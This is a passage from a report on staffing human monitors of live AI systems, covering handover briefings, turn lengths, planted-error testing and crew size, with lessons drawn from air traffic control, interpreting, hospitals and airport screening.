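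Interpreters in another survey, by Baumann, had cut their turns to 5 to 10 minutes to cope with the mental load. That makes 6 to 12 turns an hour instead of two, and each handover is harder in that setting.

Chmiel et al. also ran an experiment on where the boothmate should be. Each of 36 professional interpreters interpreted three speeches of about 16 minutes. For one speech, a boothmate sat beside them and wrote prompts on a notepad. For another, the boothmate typed the prompts into a chat from a different room. For the third, the two shared a "virtual booth", where they could also see and hear each other. The boothmate was a trained interpreter who followed a script and gave prompts for 55 of the 100 figures, names and rare words that the researchers scored.

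Interpreters got 80% of these items right with the boothmate beside them or in the virtual booth and 78% with only a chat, a small but statistically significant difference. Being prompted mattered much more, with interpreters getting 87% of the prompted items right and 68% of the others. Some of that 19-point gap could come from the choice of items, because the script specified in advance which ones to prompt, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

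The interpreters didn't hand over during the speeches, so the experiment can't show whether remote handovers go wrong more often. But eye tracking showed that interpreters in the virtual booth looked at their boothmate's video only 0.5% of the time, or about five seconds in 16 minutes. An active interpreter would probably miss a colleague who raised a hand on camera. Monitors who work in different places need to signal a handover with a sound, or with a message in the part of the screen where the active monitor is already looking.

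### The controllers' relief briefing

FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) was written for people who might otherwise depend on memory. It divides the relief of a controller into four steps:

1. The incoming controller previews the position by reading the status displays, watching the traffic and listening to the radio, then tells the outgoing controller to start the briefing.
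2. The outgoing controller gives a spoken briefing. It covers anything abnormal that the displays don't show, the current traffic, and the communication status of each aircraft. The incoming controller asks questions until the situation is clear.
3. The incoming controller says or otherwise indicates that they have taken responsibility. The outgoing controller releases the position and notes the time.
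4. The outgoing controller stays to look for anything they left out, watches how the colleague is doing, and helps or calls for help if necessary.

Both controllers are equally responsible for a complete briefing, and the incoming one has to resolve any open questions before accepting the position. The incoming controller therefore has a duty to refuse a poor briefing, which may be hard for a junior person relieving a senior one.

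AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard* explains that each air traffic control position has a second headset socket, which makes some overlap possible. Someone plugged into it can override the main operator's transmission, as an instructor might do with a trainee. A similar arrangement for an AI agent would let either monitor stop the agent during a handover, but let only one approve its actions.

The FAA has added to the procedure over the years. It made communication status part of the briefing on the advice of a team that had studied how controllers establish, transfer and lose contact with aircraft. More recently, it told controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing (*Explanation of Changes*). A monitoring team could build its own checklist the same way, adding an item whenever a handover goes wrong.

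*Hand-over/take-over of operational positions*, a guidance page, tells the outgoing air traffic controller to tidy the working position before handing over and asks colleagues not to distract the pair. *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* warns about replacing two controllers at once, since neither newcomer may have the full picture and the people who had it have left. A monitoring team can avoid this by always having the support monitor take over as active monitor, so that only one person is new at any time.

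### Errors in the first ten minutes

US controllers make more errors in their first ten minutes at a position than in any later ten-minute period. This looks like evidence of poor handovers, and past efforts to reduce the errors often focused on the briefing.

In *En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008) examined 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which controllers let aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Investigators had listed the handover briefing as a cause in 455 of them but recorded what was wrong with it in only 37. For errors in the first ten minutes after a handover, they had marked "did not use the briefed information" nine times and "incomplete briefing" five times. These numbers are too small to tell which is more common, but they show that a complete briefing isn't always enough.

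Bailey and colleagues suggest one reason. An incoming controller should first work out what the outgoing one was planning, but may skip this and rely on a general feel for that piece of airspace. If the outgoing controller had intended to turn an aircraft in five minutes' time, the new one may let it fly straight on. The outgoing controller usually stays to watch for less than 30 seconds, which is too short to notice the missed turn.

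The researchers couldn't tell how many errors to expect early in a turn, because they had no records of ordinary turns without errors. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, obtained records of about 1.4 million turns at six control centres in 2006. Every turn has a first ten minutes, but many end before the hour, so there are more chances to make an early error. The rates below allow for this:

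| Minutes at the position | Errors | Controllers still at the position | Errors per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 11–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 21–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 31–40 | 36 | 1,035,214 | 3.5 |
| 41–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 |
| 51–60 | 24 | 681,312 | 3.5 |
| 61–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |

The early peak almost disappears. Bailey compared the first ten minutes with the second and still estimated that 14 of the 52 earliest errors (27%) might be related to the relief process. But that estimate uses rates rounded to four and three per 100,000. With the unrounded rates, the excess is between four and five errors, or about 9% of the 52, and could easily be chance.

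Handovers could still do some harm. Bailey and colleagues point out that controllers usually relieve each other when traffic is light. If the first ten minutes of a turn are quieter than the rest, they should also have a lower error rate, but they don't. Taking over may cancel out the advantage of light traffic. To find out, researchers would have to compare controllers who had just taken over with others handling the same amount of traffic later in a turn.

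### Handovers in hospitals

Anaesthetists sometimes hand over to a colleague in the middle of an operation, which is more like a handover between monitors than an ordinary shift change is. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* followed 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario. Those whose anaesthetist had handed over were more likely to die within 30 days and within a year. A review of 14 studies, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, puts the combined risk of death and serious complications in hospital 44% higher after a handover.

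The review urges caution, and 13 of its studies used existing records. Long, complicated operations are more dangerous and more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift, so handovers would be associated with deaths even if they did no harm. Researchers can adjust for the patient's condition, but the records may not show everything that went wrong before the handover.

Better evidence supports using a structured handover when shifts change. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, trained junior doctors at nine children's units in the United States and Canada to use a scheme called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The doctors also attended a two-hour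 workshop, practised in role plays and got feedback from senior staff.

The researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and for the same calendar months after it. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Harm that the doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the programme.

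The study had no comparison hospitals, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Errors at one hospital fell unusually sharply, from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction is about 17%. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six.

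Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that surgical teams were still writing better handovers 18 months after their training, but readmissions and several complications had not changed significantly. Better handovers don't guarantee better outcomes, especially when most problems have other causes.

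I-PASS may not suit a handover every half hour. The junior doctors handed over about 11 patients at a time, so a full session took nearly half an hour. The incoming doctor had usually been away for hours, whereas a support monitor has been watching the same stream. Even a two-and-a-half-minute briefing would take up a twelfth of each half-hour turn, and people who recite the same list twice an hour may stop paying attention to it.

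In a pair, the outgoing monitor also stays in the next chair, so the new active monitor can ask about anything left out of the handover. Information is more likely to be lost when somebody leaves the room, so the I-PASS results are most useful for the start of a shift or a monitor's return from a long break. Between ordinary turns, the two colleagues can cover only what has changed since the last handover. When choosing a turn length, a team still has to account for the time these handovers take and the errors they cause.

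### A handover for an AI agent

There don't seem to be any tests of handovers between people who monitor AI agents, so the invented example below borrows from how controllers and hospitals hand over. An agent is moving a company's old invoices to a new storage system and has to ask before it deletes anything. Priya is the active monitor, and Omar takes over at 14:30 after a lunch break.

| Item | Priya's note |
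|---|---|
| Task and permissions | The user's words: "Move the 2019–2022 invoices and remove the old copies once they're safe." The agent may copy files freely. It must not touch anything from 2023 onwards. |
| Actions in progress | Copying 2021. Should finish at about 14:50. Nothing else is running. |
| Open doubts | 312 invoices from 2020 are smaller in the new system than in the old one. This could be compression or missing pages. I asked Lena in accounts at 14:12 and she hasn't replied. |
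| Recent overrides | At 14:08 I refused a request to delete the 2020 originals. Expect the agent to ask again. |
| Muted alerts | "Storage nearly full", muted until 14:45 because the copies take up extra space. |
| Stop control | I have it until you say "I have the stop". |

Omar reads the note, watches the agent for a minute or two and asks questions. He then restates the open doubt in his own words and checks that the stop control works from his account. When he says "I have the stop", Priya confirms it and writes down the time. From then on, only Omar approves actions. Priya stays beside him until he has dealt with at least one request that needed some thought, and either of them can stop the agent while she is there.

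At 14:36, the agent asks again to delete the 2020 originals. It says, correctly, that the old and new systems contain the same number of files. Omar refuses and calls Lena because he knows from the note about the file sizes and the earlier refusal. Without the note, he would have had little reason to refuse, and if the 312 smaller files do have pages missing, approving the request would have destroyed the only complete copies.

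He could still forget, just as some of the controllers forgot information from their briefings. Priya can make that less likely by pinning a note about the doubt next to the approval button. Better still, she could block deletions from the 2020 folder until Lena replies, so that nobody has to remember.

The user's exact words belong in the handover note because a summary can change what the user permitted. For example, shortening "remove the old copies once they're safe" to "remove the old copies" broadens the permission by dropping the condition.

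A muted alert is easy to leave out of a handover because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Omar could take the silence to mean that the storage system had plenty of room. Setting an end time for every muted alert at least brings it back if both monitors forget about it.

### When to wait, and when to pause the agent

Priya and Omar should put off the handover if the agent is halfway through something it can't undo, or if an alert has just gone off and neither of them knows why. Priya has the most recent knowledge of the problem, so she should normally stay in charge until they know what is happening. They should also wait if Omar has a question that affects whether the next action is safe.

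Delaying a handover keeps the more tired person in charge, so the team needs to limit the delay. Five minutes might be reasonable for an agent that works quickly, but no research supports that figure. If the monitors still can't hand over safely by then, they should pause the agent.

An overloaded monitor should pause the agent before handing over. In Bailey and colleagues' cases, time pressure appeared mainly when a controller had too much traffic and somebody took over some of it. Often the controller had asked for help too late, or the supervisor had been slow to act. Monitors can often stop an agent while they explain the situation, which controllers can't do with aircraft in the air.

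If the agent asks permission for every action, not answering is enough to hold it. An agent that works under an automated monitor will carry on, so the team needs a separate pause control and should test it before they depend on it. A safe pause might go like this:

1. Block new actions. Stop the current step at once if it is doing harm. Otherwise, let it finish if interrupting it could leave files half changed.
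2. Check that everything has stopped, including scheduled jobs and any other agents that this one started.
3. Write down what the agent has finished, what it hasn't, and what it was about to do.
4. Brief the incoming monitor and transfer the stop control.
5. Compare the note with the actual files before restarting, because somebody else may have changed them during the pause.

A live speaker won't pause for a handover, so an outgoing caption corrector should usually stay until the next natural break. If the corrector has to leave suddenly and nobody is ready to take over, the organisers can leave the captions on and tell the audience that nobody is checking them.

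## Choosing a turn length from a team's own error data

Short turns keep monitors fresh, but they add handovers, and a monitor who has just taken over may miss more errors for a few minutes. A team can work out which turn length best balances these effects if it knows how quickly its monitors get worse at catching errors and how many extra errors they miss after each handover. It can estimate both by planting known errors in the stream, as airports plant fake guns and bombs to test screeners. The estimates can be rough because turns somewhat longer or shorter than the best length work almost as well.

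### A model with three numbers

The model below is an illustration that nobody has fitted to people who monitor AI. It uses three quantities:

- r is how much the chance of missing an error rises with each minute of the turn.
- c is how much higher that chance is just after a handover.
- h is how many minutes the handover effect lasts.

In a turn of T minutes, the decline starts at zero and reaches rT by the end, so it averages rT/2. The handover adds c for h of the T minutes, which averages ch/T. Added together, they give the misses beyond those of a fresh monitor who knows the situation:

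extra misses = rT/2 + ch/T

A longer turn raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

best turn = √(2ch/r)

Suppose r is 0.002, so that monitors miss six more errors in every hundred after half an hour. Meuter and Lacherez found a similar drop in detection, seven points in 30 minutes, in baggage screeners working at a fast pace. The values for c and h are guesses.

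| Example | r | c | h | Best turn | Extra misses per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.002 | 0.3 | 2 | 24 minutes | 4.9 |
| Monitors take longer to catch up | 0.002 | 0.3 | 5 | 39 minutes | 7.7 |
| Monitors decline more slowly | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 2 | 49 minutes | 2.4 |
| Better handover | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2 | 14 minutes | 2.8 |

The first answer is close to the interpreters' half hour only because of the values chosen for c and h, so it isn't evidence for their rule.

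Most of the benefit in the last row comes from the better handovers. A team that improved its handovers this way but kept its 24-minute turns would cut its extra misses from 4.9 to 3.3 per hundred errors. Shortening the turns to 14 minutes would save only another half a miss.

Turn lengths close to the best one work nearly as well. In the first example, extra misses are 5.5 per hundred with 15-minute turns, 5.0 with 20 or 30 minutes, 5.5 with 40 and 7.0 with 60. The square root also reduces the effect of estimation errors on the chosen length. If a team thinks its monitors decline four times as fast as they do, it will choose turns half as long as the best ones and have 25% more extra misses than necessary.

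### When monitors don't decline in a straight line

Monitors' performance might hold steady before it starts to decline, like that of Turan's simulated reviewer. If it holds steady for C minutes, the best turn length becomes √(C² + 2ch/r). With C = 20 and the other values from the first example, the best turn is about 32 minutes instead of 24.

Laboratory observers often did the opposite, losing most of their accuracy early and then levelling off. Suppose monitors lose ten points over the first 30 minutes, then no more. With c at 0.3 and h at 2, the best turn is 19 minutes. But if they take five minutes to catch up after a handover, a 30-minute turn and a two-hour turn produce the same number of misses. If catching up takes even longer, longer turns are always better for accuracy, because accuracy stops falling after 30 minutes.

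Air traffic controllers' risk of error doesn't change steadily with time at the position either. Darby (2012), in *Four Degrees of Separation*, summarises Bailey's analysis of controllers' errors by time at the position. The risk was lowest between minutes 81 and 100, at about two errors per 100,000 controllers, and highest between minutes 111 and 120, at about six. Bailey's report treats the late peak as consistent with fatigue, but fatigue alone is unlikely to explain why the risk was lowest after about an hour and a half. Only 34 of the 290 errors happened after minute 70, so chance could have strongly affected both figures.

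The model also assumes that each rest fully restores the monitor. If it doesn't, the monitor starts each turn a little worse than the last, and the formula will underestimate misses late in the day. Shorter turns may not fix this when two people alternate, because each person's rests get shorter too. If they don't, the team would need a third person or a shorter day.

Finally, the model assumes a constant workload. If outputs arrive twice as fast and monitors' fatigue depends on how many they check, r doubles and the best turn in the first example falls from 24 minutes to 17. A team with busy and quiet periods could choose a turn length that suits the busy periods, or define a turn by the number of outputs checked instead of by minutes.

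### What airports learned from planting threats

The planted threats in the airport studies came from threat image projection, a technique airports usually apply to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted threats from one airport. Studies like theirs are a useful guide to planting errors in AI output.

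Planted errors have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. Some of the fake items passed through solid objects such as the heel of a shoe, some sat at odd angles, and some were placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among items projected onto loose objects in a tray, 65% had at least one of these problems, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

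This inflated the hit rate only slightly. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that an item at an odd angle was 6.5 percentage points easier to catch. About one image in six had this fault, so it raised the overall hit rate by only about one point. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to catch.

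An AI system's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors. A caption team could replace a correct name with one the recogniser has confused with it before. Random nonsense would be too easy to spot, and a monitor could learn to look for it while missing plausible errors.

Some airports make complete fake images in advance, including the bag, so that someone can check each one for faults. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag. A team could also prepare an entire false request from an agent in advance, but a planted caption error has to fit what the speaker is saying at that moment.

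The software should plant errors at random times. When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the technique, the software showed fake threats at random throughout a screener's time on duty, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). If a monitoring team always planted errors at minutes 5 and 25, its monitors would soon learn to concentrate at those times. The software should also choose at random which errors appear early and which appear late. Otherwise, monitors might miss a few errors near the end of the turn because they were hard, and the misses could be mistaken for fatigue.

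### Getting the error back out

A planted error must never reach the audience or run on a real system, even if the monitor approves it. A caption system would need to keep the correct text and restore it before the caption goes out. An agent system would need to block the planted command and then show the genuine request. Similarly, an airport screener who finds a fake threat has to inspect the same bag again without it.

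Some caption software, such as Clevercast's, learns from corrections. If a monitor corrects an error that was planted as a test, the team has to delete any replacement rule the correction created, or that rule could put real errors into later captions.

The monitor also needs a reliable way to find out which errors were planted as tests. In April 2006, an airport screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb. It was a planted image, but the software failed to identify it as one. AviationPros reports that nothing happened when she pressed the button that should have revealed the test. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and no planes left for more than an hour. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, adds that staff searched the bags on the belt by hand for the nonexistent object. A supervisor with a separate list of planted errors could check in seconds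 whether an error was a test.

The opposite and more dangerous mistake is to assume that a real error is a test, which a monitor may do after seeing dozens of planted errors and no real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was planted in it, and they recommend keeping covert tests with real objects too. Monitors should treat every error as real until the system identifies it as planted, and then recheck the genuine output.

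### More errors make people readier to flag

Planting errors changes the hit rate it is meant to measure. If an AI system makes one serious error in 1,000 outputs and the team plants 20 more, errors become 21 times as common. Monitors would probably flag more readily, as baggage screeners did in the simulated test with more threats. Airports want this effect because it helps screeners catch real threats, but it also means the measured hit rate applies only while the planting continues.

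The effect on r is harder to predict. Planted errors give monitors practice and feedback, which may slow their decline. If the team stops planting errors but keeps the same turn length, the turns could be too long. The team should also ignore the first few days of data, when monitors are still adjusting to the new error rate.

One planted error every ten minutes is about one in 110 caption boxes, at the low end of the range airports use. For someone who approves an agent's action every 30 seconds, the same schedule would be one in 20 actions, above the usual airport range. A team doing that work might plant one every 20 minutes and collect data for twice as long.

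### Two hundred planted errors, or many more

To estimate r, a team can compare hit rates early and late in the turn. It should leave out the first few minutes, when the handover may still affect hit rates. In a half-hour turn, it could compare minutes 5 to 10 with minutes 25 to 30.

If the true hit rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors needed in each period is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

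The 7.85 reflects the common standards of a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 in each period.

Two monitors who cover seven hours in half-hour turns work 14 turns a day between them. If the software plants three errors per turn at random, each five-minute period of the turn gets about seven errors a day, so reaching 200 per period takes nearly six weeks.

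Smaller declines take far longer to detect. With r at 0.002, as in the first example, the hit rate falls by four points in 20 minutes, and a team would need about 1,000 planted errors in each period to detect the drop. Comparing 30-minute turns with 60-minute turns would take even more, over 5,000 planted errors under each, because in the model the longer turns cause only two more misses per hundred errors. A small team can find out whether its monitors' hit rate falls steeply, but probably can't measure a gentle decline without pooling data with other teams.

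The errors also provide less information when they come from a few people. In Buser's airport study, differences between screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in hits. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ is the share of variation due to differences between people. If 20 people supply ten errors each, their 200 errors provide as much information as about 105 independent ones. With five errors each, the team would need 56 people and 280 errors to match 200 independent errors.

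This correction matters most if different people supply the early and late errors. If everyone supplies equal numbers of both, differences in general skill largely cancel out, but differences in how fast people tire do not. A team should therefore still draw the errors from as many monitors as it can.

Even 200 errors per period give only a rough estimate of how much the hit rate falls. If the team finds hit rates of 90% and 80% in two periods 20 minutes apart, the true fall could plausibly be between 3 and 17 percentage points. With ch at 0.6, as in the first example, the best turn length would then be anywhere from 12 to 28 minutes.

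The formula uses only the product of c and h, so the team doesn't need to estimate them separately. If monitors miss 12 percentage points more in the first five minutes than expected from the later trend, ch is 0.12 × 5, or 0.6. Grouping errors into longer periods can hide the effect. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which each of a controller's first three ten-minute periods contained 15% to 18% of all errors. A problem that lasted two minutes after each handover would be hard to see in those figures.

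### Quicker signals, and how they mislead

Testing with planted errors takes weeks, so a team may want a faster measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking how often the monitor disagrees with the agent, and whether the monitor still asks for more information when the stakes rise.

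Falling review times are hard to interpret. The airport screeners in Buser's study sped up as a session went on, even at paces where their hit rate showed no clear fall. A supervisor who relieved everyone who sped up would have replaced many people who were still catching threats. Over the four months of the study, decisions became slower and hit rates rose, so a supervisor also has to choose the comparison period carefully. A slow review isn't always a careful one, since a daydreaming monitor also takes longer.

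Like the approval rate, the override rate, or how often the monitor rejects an output, changes when the AI system improves. Monitors may also differ in what they reject, even when rested. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real reviewers may not differ that much, but a change in who is on duty could easily look like a change in attention. It is safer to compare each monitor's results with their own earlier ones on the same version of the system.

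Requests for more information have been tested less. An experienced monitor may need to ask for less, and a better display removes the need to ask.

Self-reports are easy to collect but vary a lot. The 39-minute average at which screeners said it became hard to continue came from only 15 people and had a standard deviation of nine minutes, so a turn of that length would be too long for about half of them. People can also fail to notice their own decline, as interpreters seem to. A sensible rule is to let monitors end a turn early when they feel tired but not extend it because they feel fine.

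### One miss doesn't mean someone is tired

Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but a single miss is too weak a signal. A fresh monitor who catches 80% of planted errors and sees three per turn will miss at least one in about half of all turns. Requiring two misses in a row cuts these false warnings to 7% of turns. But that rule would also fail to flag about three-quarters of turns by a tired monitor who catches only 60%.

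Judging individuals takes far more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 125 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for a person call for at least 0.8, which took about 214 threats, and ideally 0.9, which took about 481. In the last half-year of the study, no screener had seen enough threats to reach 0.9. Hit rates had risen above 90% by then, perhaps partly because screeners recognised the images, and this left little difference between people to measure.

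EU airports nevertheless use the scores to assess individual screeners. Those who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their results.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measures like these are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. A monitor whose pay depends on catching planted errors could flag almost everything. Monitors could also warn one another about the current set of planted errors, or learn the small signs that give such errors away.

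A team can detect the first trick by recording false alarms. Airports often can't count false alarms separately, because their systems group bags rejected for an oversized bottle of liquid with bags wrongly suspected of hiding a bomb. An AI team can avoid this problem by recording the reason for each flag.

Employers should tell monitors that the stream contains planted errors, what the team records and who can see it. Setting a turn length requires only the team's totals by minute, so the employer can show individual results only to the person concerned and delete the names after the analysis. If managers also use the data for discipline, it will probably become less useful for planning turns.

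### Where to start, and when to change

A new team has no error data of its own, so it has to choose its first turn length by judgement. The turn lengths below are cautious starting points based on evidence from similar jobs, and no study has tested them.

| Kind of live oversight | Starting turn | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising a machine interpreter | 15 minutes | The monitor follows two languages at once |
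| Correcting captions with many errors | 20 minutes | The load is close to interpreting, and handover is quick |
| Checking accurate captions | 20 minutes | Laboratory observers lost accuracy early, and handover is quick |
| Approving an agent's actions | 30 minutes or 40 requests, whichever comes first | Handover may need a briefing, and Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands after 50 prompts |
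| Answering alerts | 60 minutes | There is little continuous watching, but each handover may need a full briefing |

A team could then revise its turns as follows:

1. Keep the starting turn until there are at least 200 planted errors from each of the early and late periods, unless monitors report that it is too long.
2. Estimate r and ch, then calculate the best turn for both the lowest and highest plausible values of r.
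3. If the current turn lies within that range, leave it alone. If not, move halfway towards the nearer end.
4. Lengthen a turn by no more than ten minutes at a time, even if the data show no decline. Results from half-hour turns give no information about minute 45.
5. Collect new data whenever the AI system, the pace of work or the rate of planted errors changes.

Very short turns make the second step difficult. In a 15-minute turn, the early and late periods are only a few minutes apart, so even a fairly steep decline barely shows. Volunteers could occasionally work a 30-minute turn to give a better estimate, while a colleague checks the same stream in case they miss a real problem.

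## Crew size, breaks and the second monitor's work

A monitor who has just finished a turn can't rest and help the colleague who took over at the same time. With two people on duty, the active monitor is alone whenever the other one rests. Adding a third person solves this, but raises the number of staff needed to cover one AI stream around the clock from about 11 to about 17. The support monitor has to help enough to justify the extra staff, and experiments on double checking suggest that a second person sometimes adds very little.

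### What the interpreter off the microphone does

NAJIT's 2020 paper lists six duties for the support interpreter in a courtroom: looking up vocabulary, confirming names and numbers, dealing with equipment problems, taking over in an emergency, correcting the active interpreter's mistakes, and interpreting objections and exchanges between the parties while the active interpreter is busy with a witness.

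In a caption team, a support monitor could check the spelling of names before the speaker uses them again. With an AI agent, they could read the log behind a request while the active monitor decides whether to approve it. They could also answer messages from the system's users so the active monitor doesn't have to look away.

Interpreters don't always help each other this much. *Boothmates Forever?* (Chmiel, 2008) reports a survey of 200 freelance AIIC members with about 25 years' experience on average. Most expected at least occasional help with finding documents (88%), writing down numbers (81%) and supplying missing terms (74%). But 45% said they sometimes left the booth when off the microphone, to make phone calls, smoke or rest. Others stayed but solved sudoku puzzles, knitted or slept.

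Fatigue was part of the reason interpreters didn't always help each other. In Chmiel's survey, 47% said it was untrue that they were too tired to listen when they weren't interpreting, and 48% said it was partially true. Habits also differed between countries. One interpreter in Paris said colleagues there usually left each other alone, because by the time anyone had written something down, "3 sentences have gone by". Only a fifth of the people Chmiel contacted replied. Those who cared about teamwork may have been more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate how much interpreters help each other.

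The respondents were most reluctant to point out a colleague's mistakes. Even when asked to, 47% did so rarely, very rarely or never. That would be a serious problem in a monitoring team, where catching missed errors is the main reason to have a second person. The team would need to agree in advance that corrections are part of the job, and give the support monitor a quiet way to make them, such as highlighting a caption on the shared screen.

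### Does a boothmate prevent errors?

Numbers are a good test because interpreters can't guess them from context. *Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support* (Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, 2018) compares error rates from several studies. Interpreters at the European Parliament got wrong or left out about 18% of numbers, compared with 40% or more in many experiments. The Parliament's interpreters had a colleague who could write the numbers down, while people in experiments usually worked alone.

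Researchers have differed on how much the colleague helps to reduce errors. According to *Fluency in rendering numbers in simultaneous interpreting* (Kajzer-Wietrzny, Ivaska and Ferraresi, 2024), the 2020 version of the Parliament study attributes the low error rate to good cooperation in the booth. Desmet and colleagues had earlier called that explanation "possible, but unverifiable". Defrancq co-wrote both the 2020 version and the earlier paper.

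The more cautious view seems right. Many of the experiments used students and speeches full of numbers. Written texts could also explain some of the gap, since having the text of a speech cut errors on names and numbers by 53% to 68% in one experiment. Speakers read more than half of the Parliament speeches in Kajzer-Wietrzny and colleagues' sample from a script, and some of those scripts may have reached the booth. Chmiel et al.'s experiment on where the boothmate should be provides better evidence for booth help, since interpreters did much better on the items their boothmate prompted.

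Software can do some of this work. Desmet and colleagues showed ten students each number on a screen as soon as the speaker had said it, and the students' error rate fell from 43.5% to 13.5%. But a person was advancing prepared slides, so the display was never wrong and hardly ever late. *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students* (Russello and Carbutto, 2023) tested real speech recognition, which transcribed 51 of 64 numbers correctly and took an average of 4.2 seconds to show them, longer than the two or three seconds interpreters can comfortably wait.

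Eight students with that software got 50% of the numbers wrong, and eight with a student boothmate got 55.6% wrong. The paper's error counts (257 with the software and 249 with a boothmate) don't match those percentages and would make the groups about equal. Either way, the test is too small to show which kind of help is better. In *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, Defrancq and Fantinuoli found that the same product was 96% precise and fast enough to use, so performance probably depends a good deal on the speech.

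A caption team would gain less from such a display, because its captions already come from a speech recogniser. If that recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", showing its output a second time repeats the error. To catch the error, the team would need a different recogniser or a person who is listening.

### Two hours with one, two or three people

People who are supporting a colleague are still working. NAJIT warns that in a long trial with a lot of interpreted evidence, two interpreters are "constantly working without a break", and recommends adding a third so that each can take a break from both interpreting and supporting.

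The timetable below applies this to an AI stream. A monitor working alone gets a 10-minute break after every 30 minutes of monitoring, as in NAJIT's model letter to judges. Pairs and crews of three change over every 20 minutes, the suggested starting length for a turn checking captions.

| Minutes | One monitor | Pair | Three in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Ana watches | Ana active, Ben supports | Ana active, Ben supports, Chloe rests |
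| 20–40 | Ana watches for 10, then has 10 off | Ben active, Ana supports | Ben active, Chloe supports, Ana rests |
| 40–60 | Ana watches | Ana active, Ben supports | Chloe active, Ana supports, Ben rests |
| 60–80 | Ana watches for 10, then has 10 off | Ben active, Ana supports | Ana active, Ben supports, Chloe rests |
| 80–100 | Ana watches | Ana active, Ben supports | Ben active, Chloe supports, Ana rests |
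| 100–120 | Ana watches for 10, then has 10 off | Ben active, Ana supports | Chloe active, Ana supports, Ben rests |

In every two hours, a lone monitor watches for 90 minutes and rests for 30. In a pair, each person spends 60 minutes on active monitoring and 60 in support, with no rest. In a crew of three, each person spends 40 minutes on active monitoring, 40 in support and 40 resting. Over a 36-hour week, active monitoring comes to 27 hours for the lone monitor, 18 for each member of the pair and 12 for each member of the three-person crew. Only the 12-hour figure is close to a UN interpreter's weekly maximum at the microphone.

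Everyone rotates from resting to supporting to active, so the person who takes over has already been following the stream for 20 minutes. If people went straight from resting to active, each handover would need a full briefing.

If there is no money for a third person, a pair could split the time between turns. After handing over, Ana would leave for ten minutes, then return and support Ben for ten before taking over again. She would get as much rest as the lone monitor, and two people would be on the stream half the time. Nobody seems to have tested this with monitors, but short breaks did reduce the decline in laboratory experiments. Given what interpreters told Chmiel, many pairs would probably end up doing something like this anyway. Planning the absences is safer, so that nobody leaves during a difficult stretch.

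All three crews still need cover for meals. A pair also needs a plan for a short emergency, such as a nosebleed, because the colleague who takes over has nobody to support or relieve them.

### Two people who each rely on the other

If one monitor catches 70% of errors and a second, equally good monitor checks independently, the two should catch 91%, because both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). A third would raise this to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives these figures as the theoretical benefit of adding people. A support monitor who spends half the time looking things up won't provide the full benefit. People may also try less hard when they know somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing.

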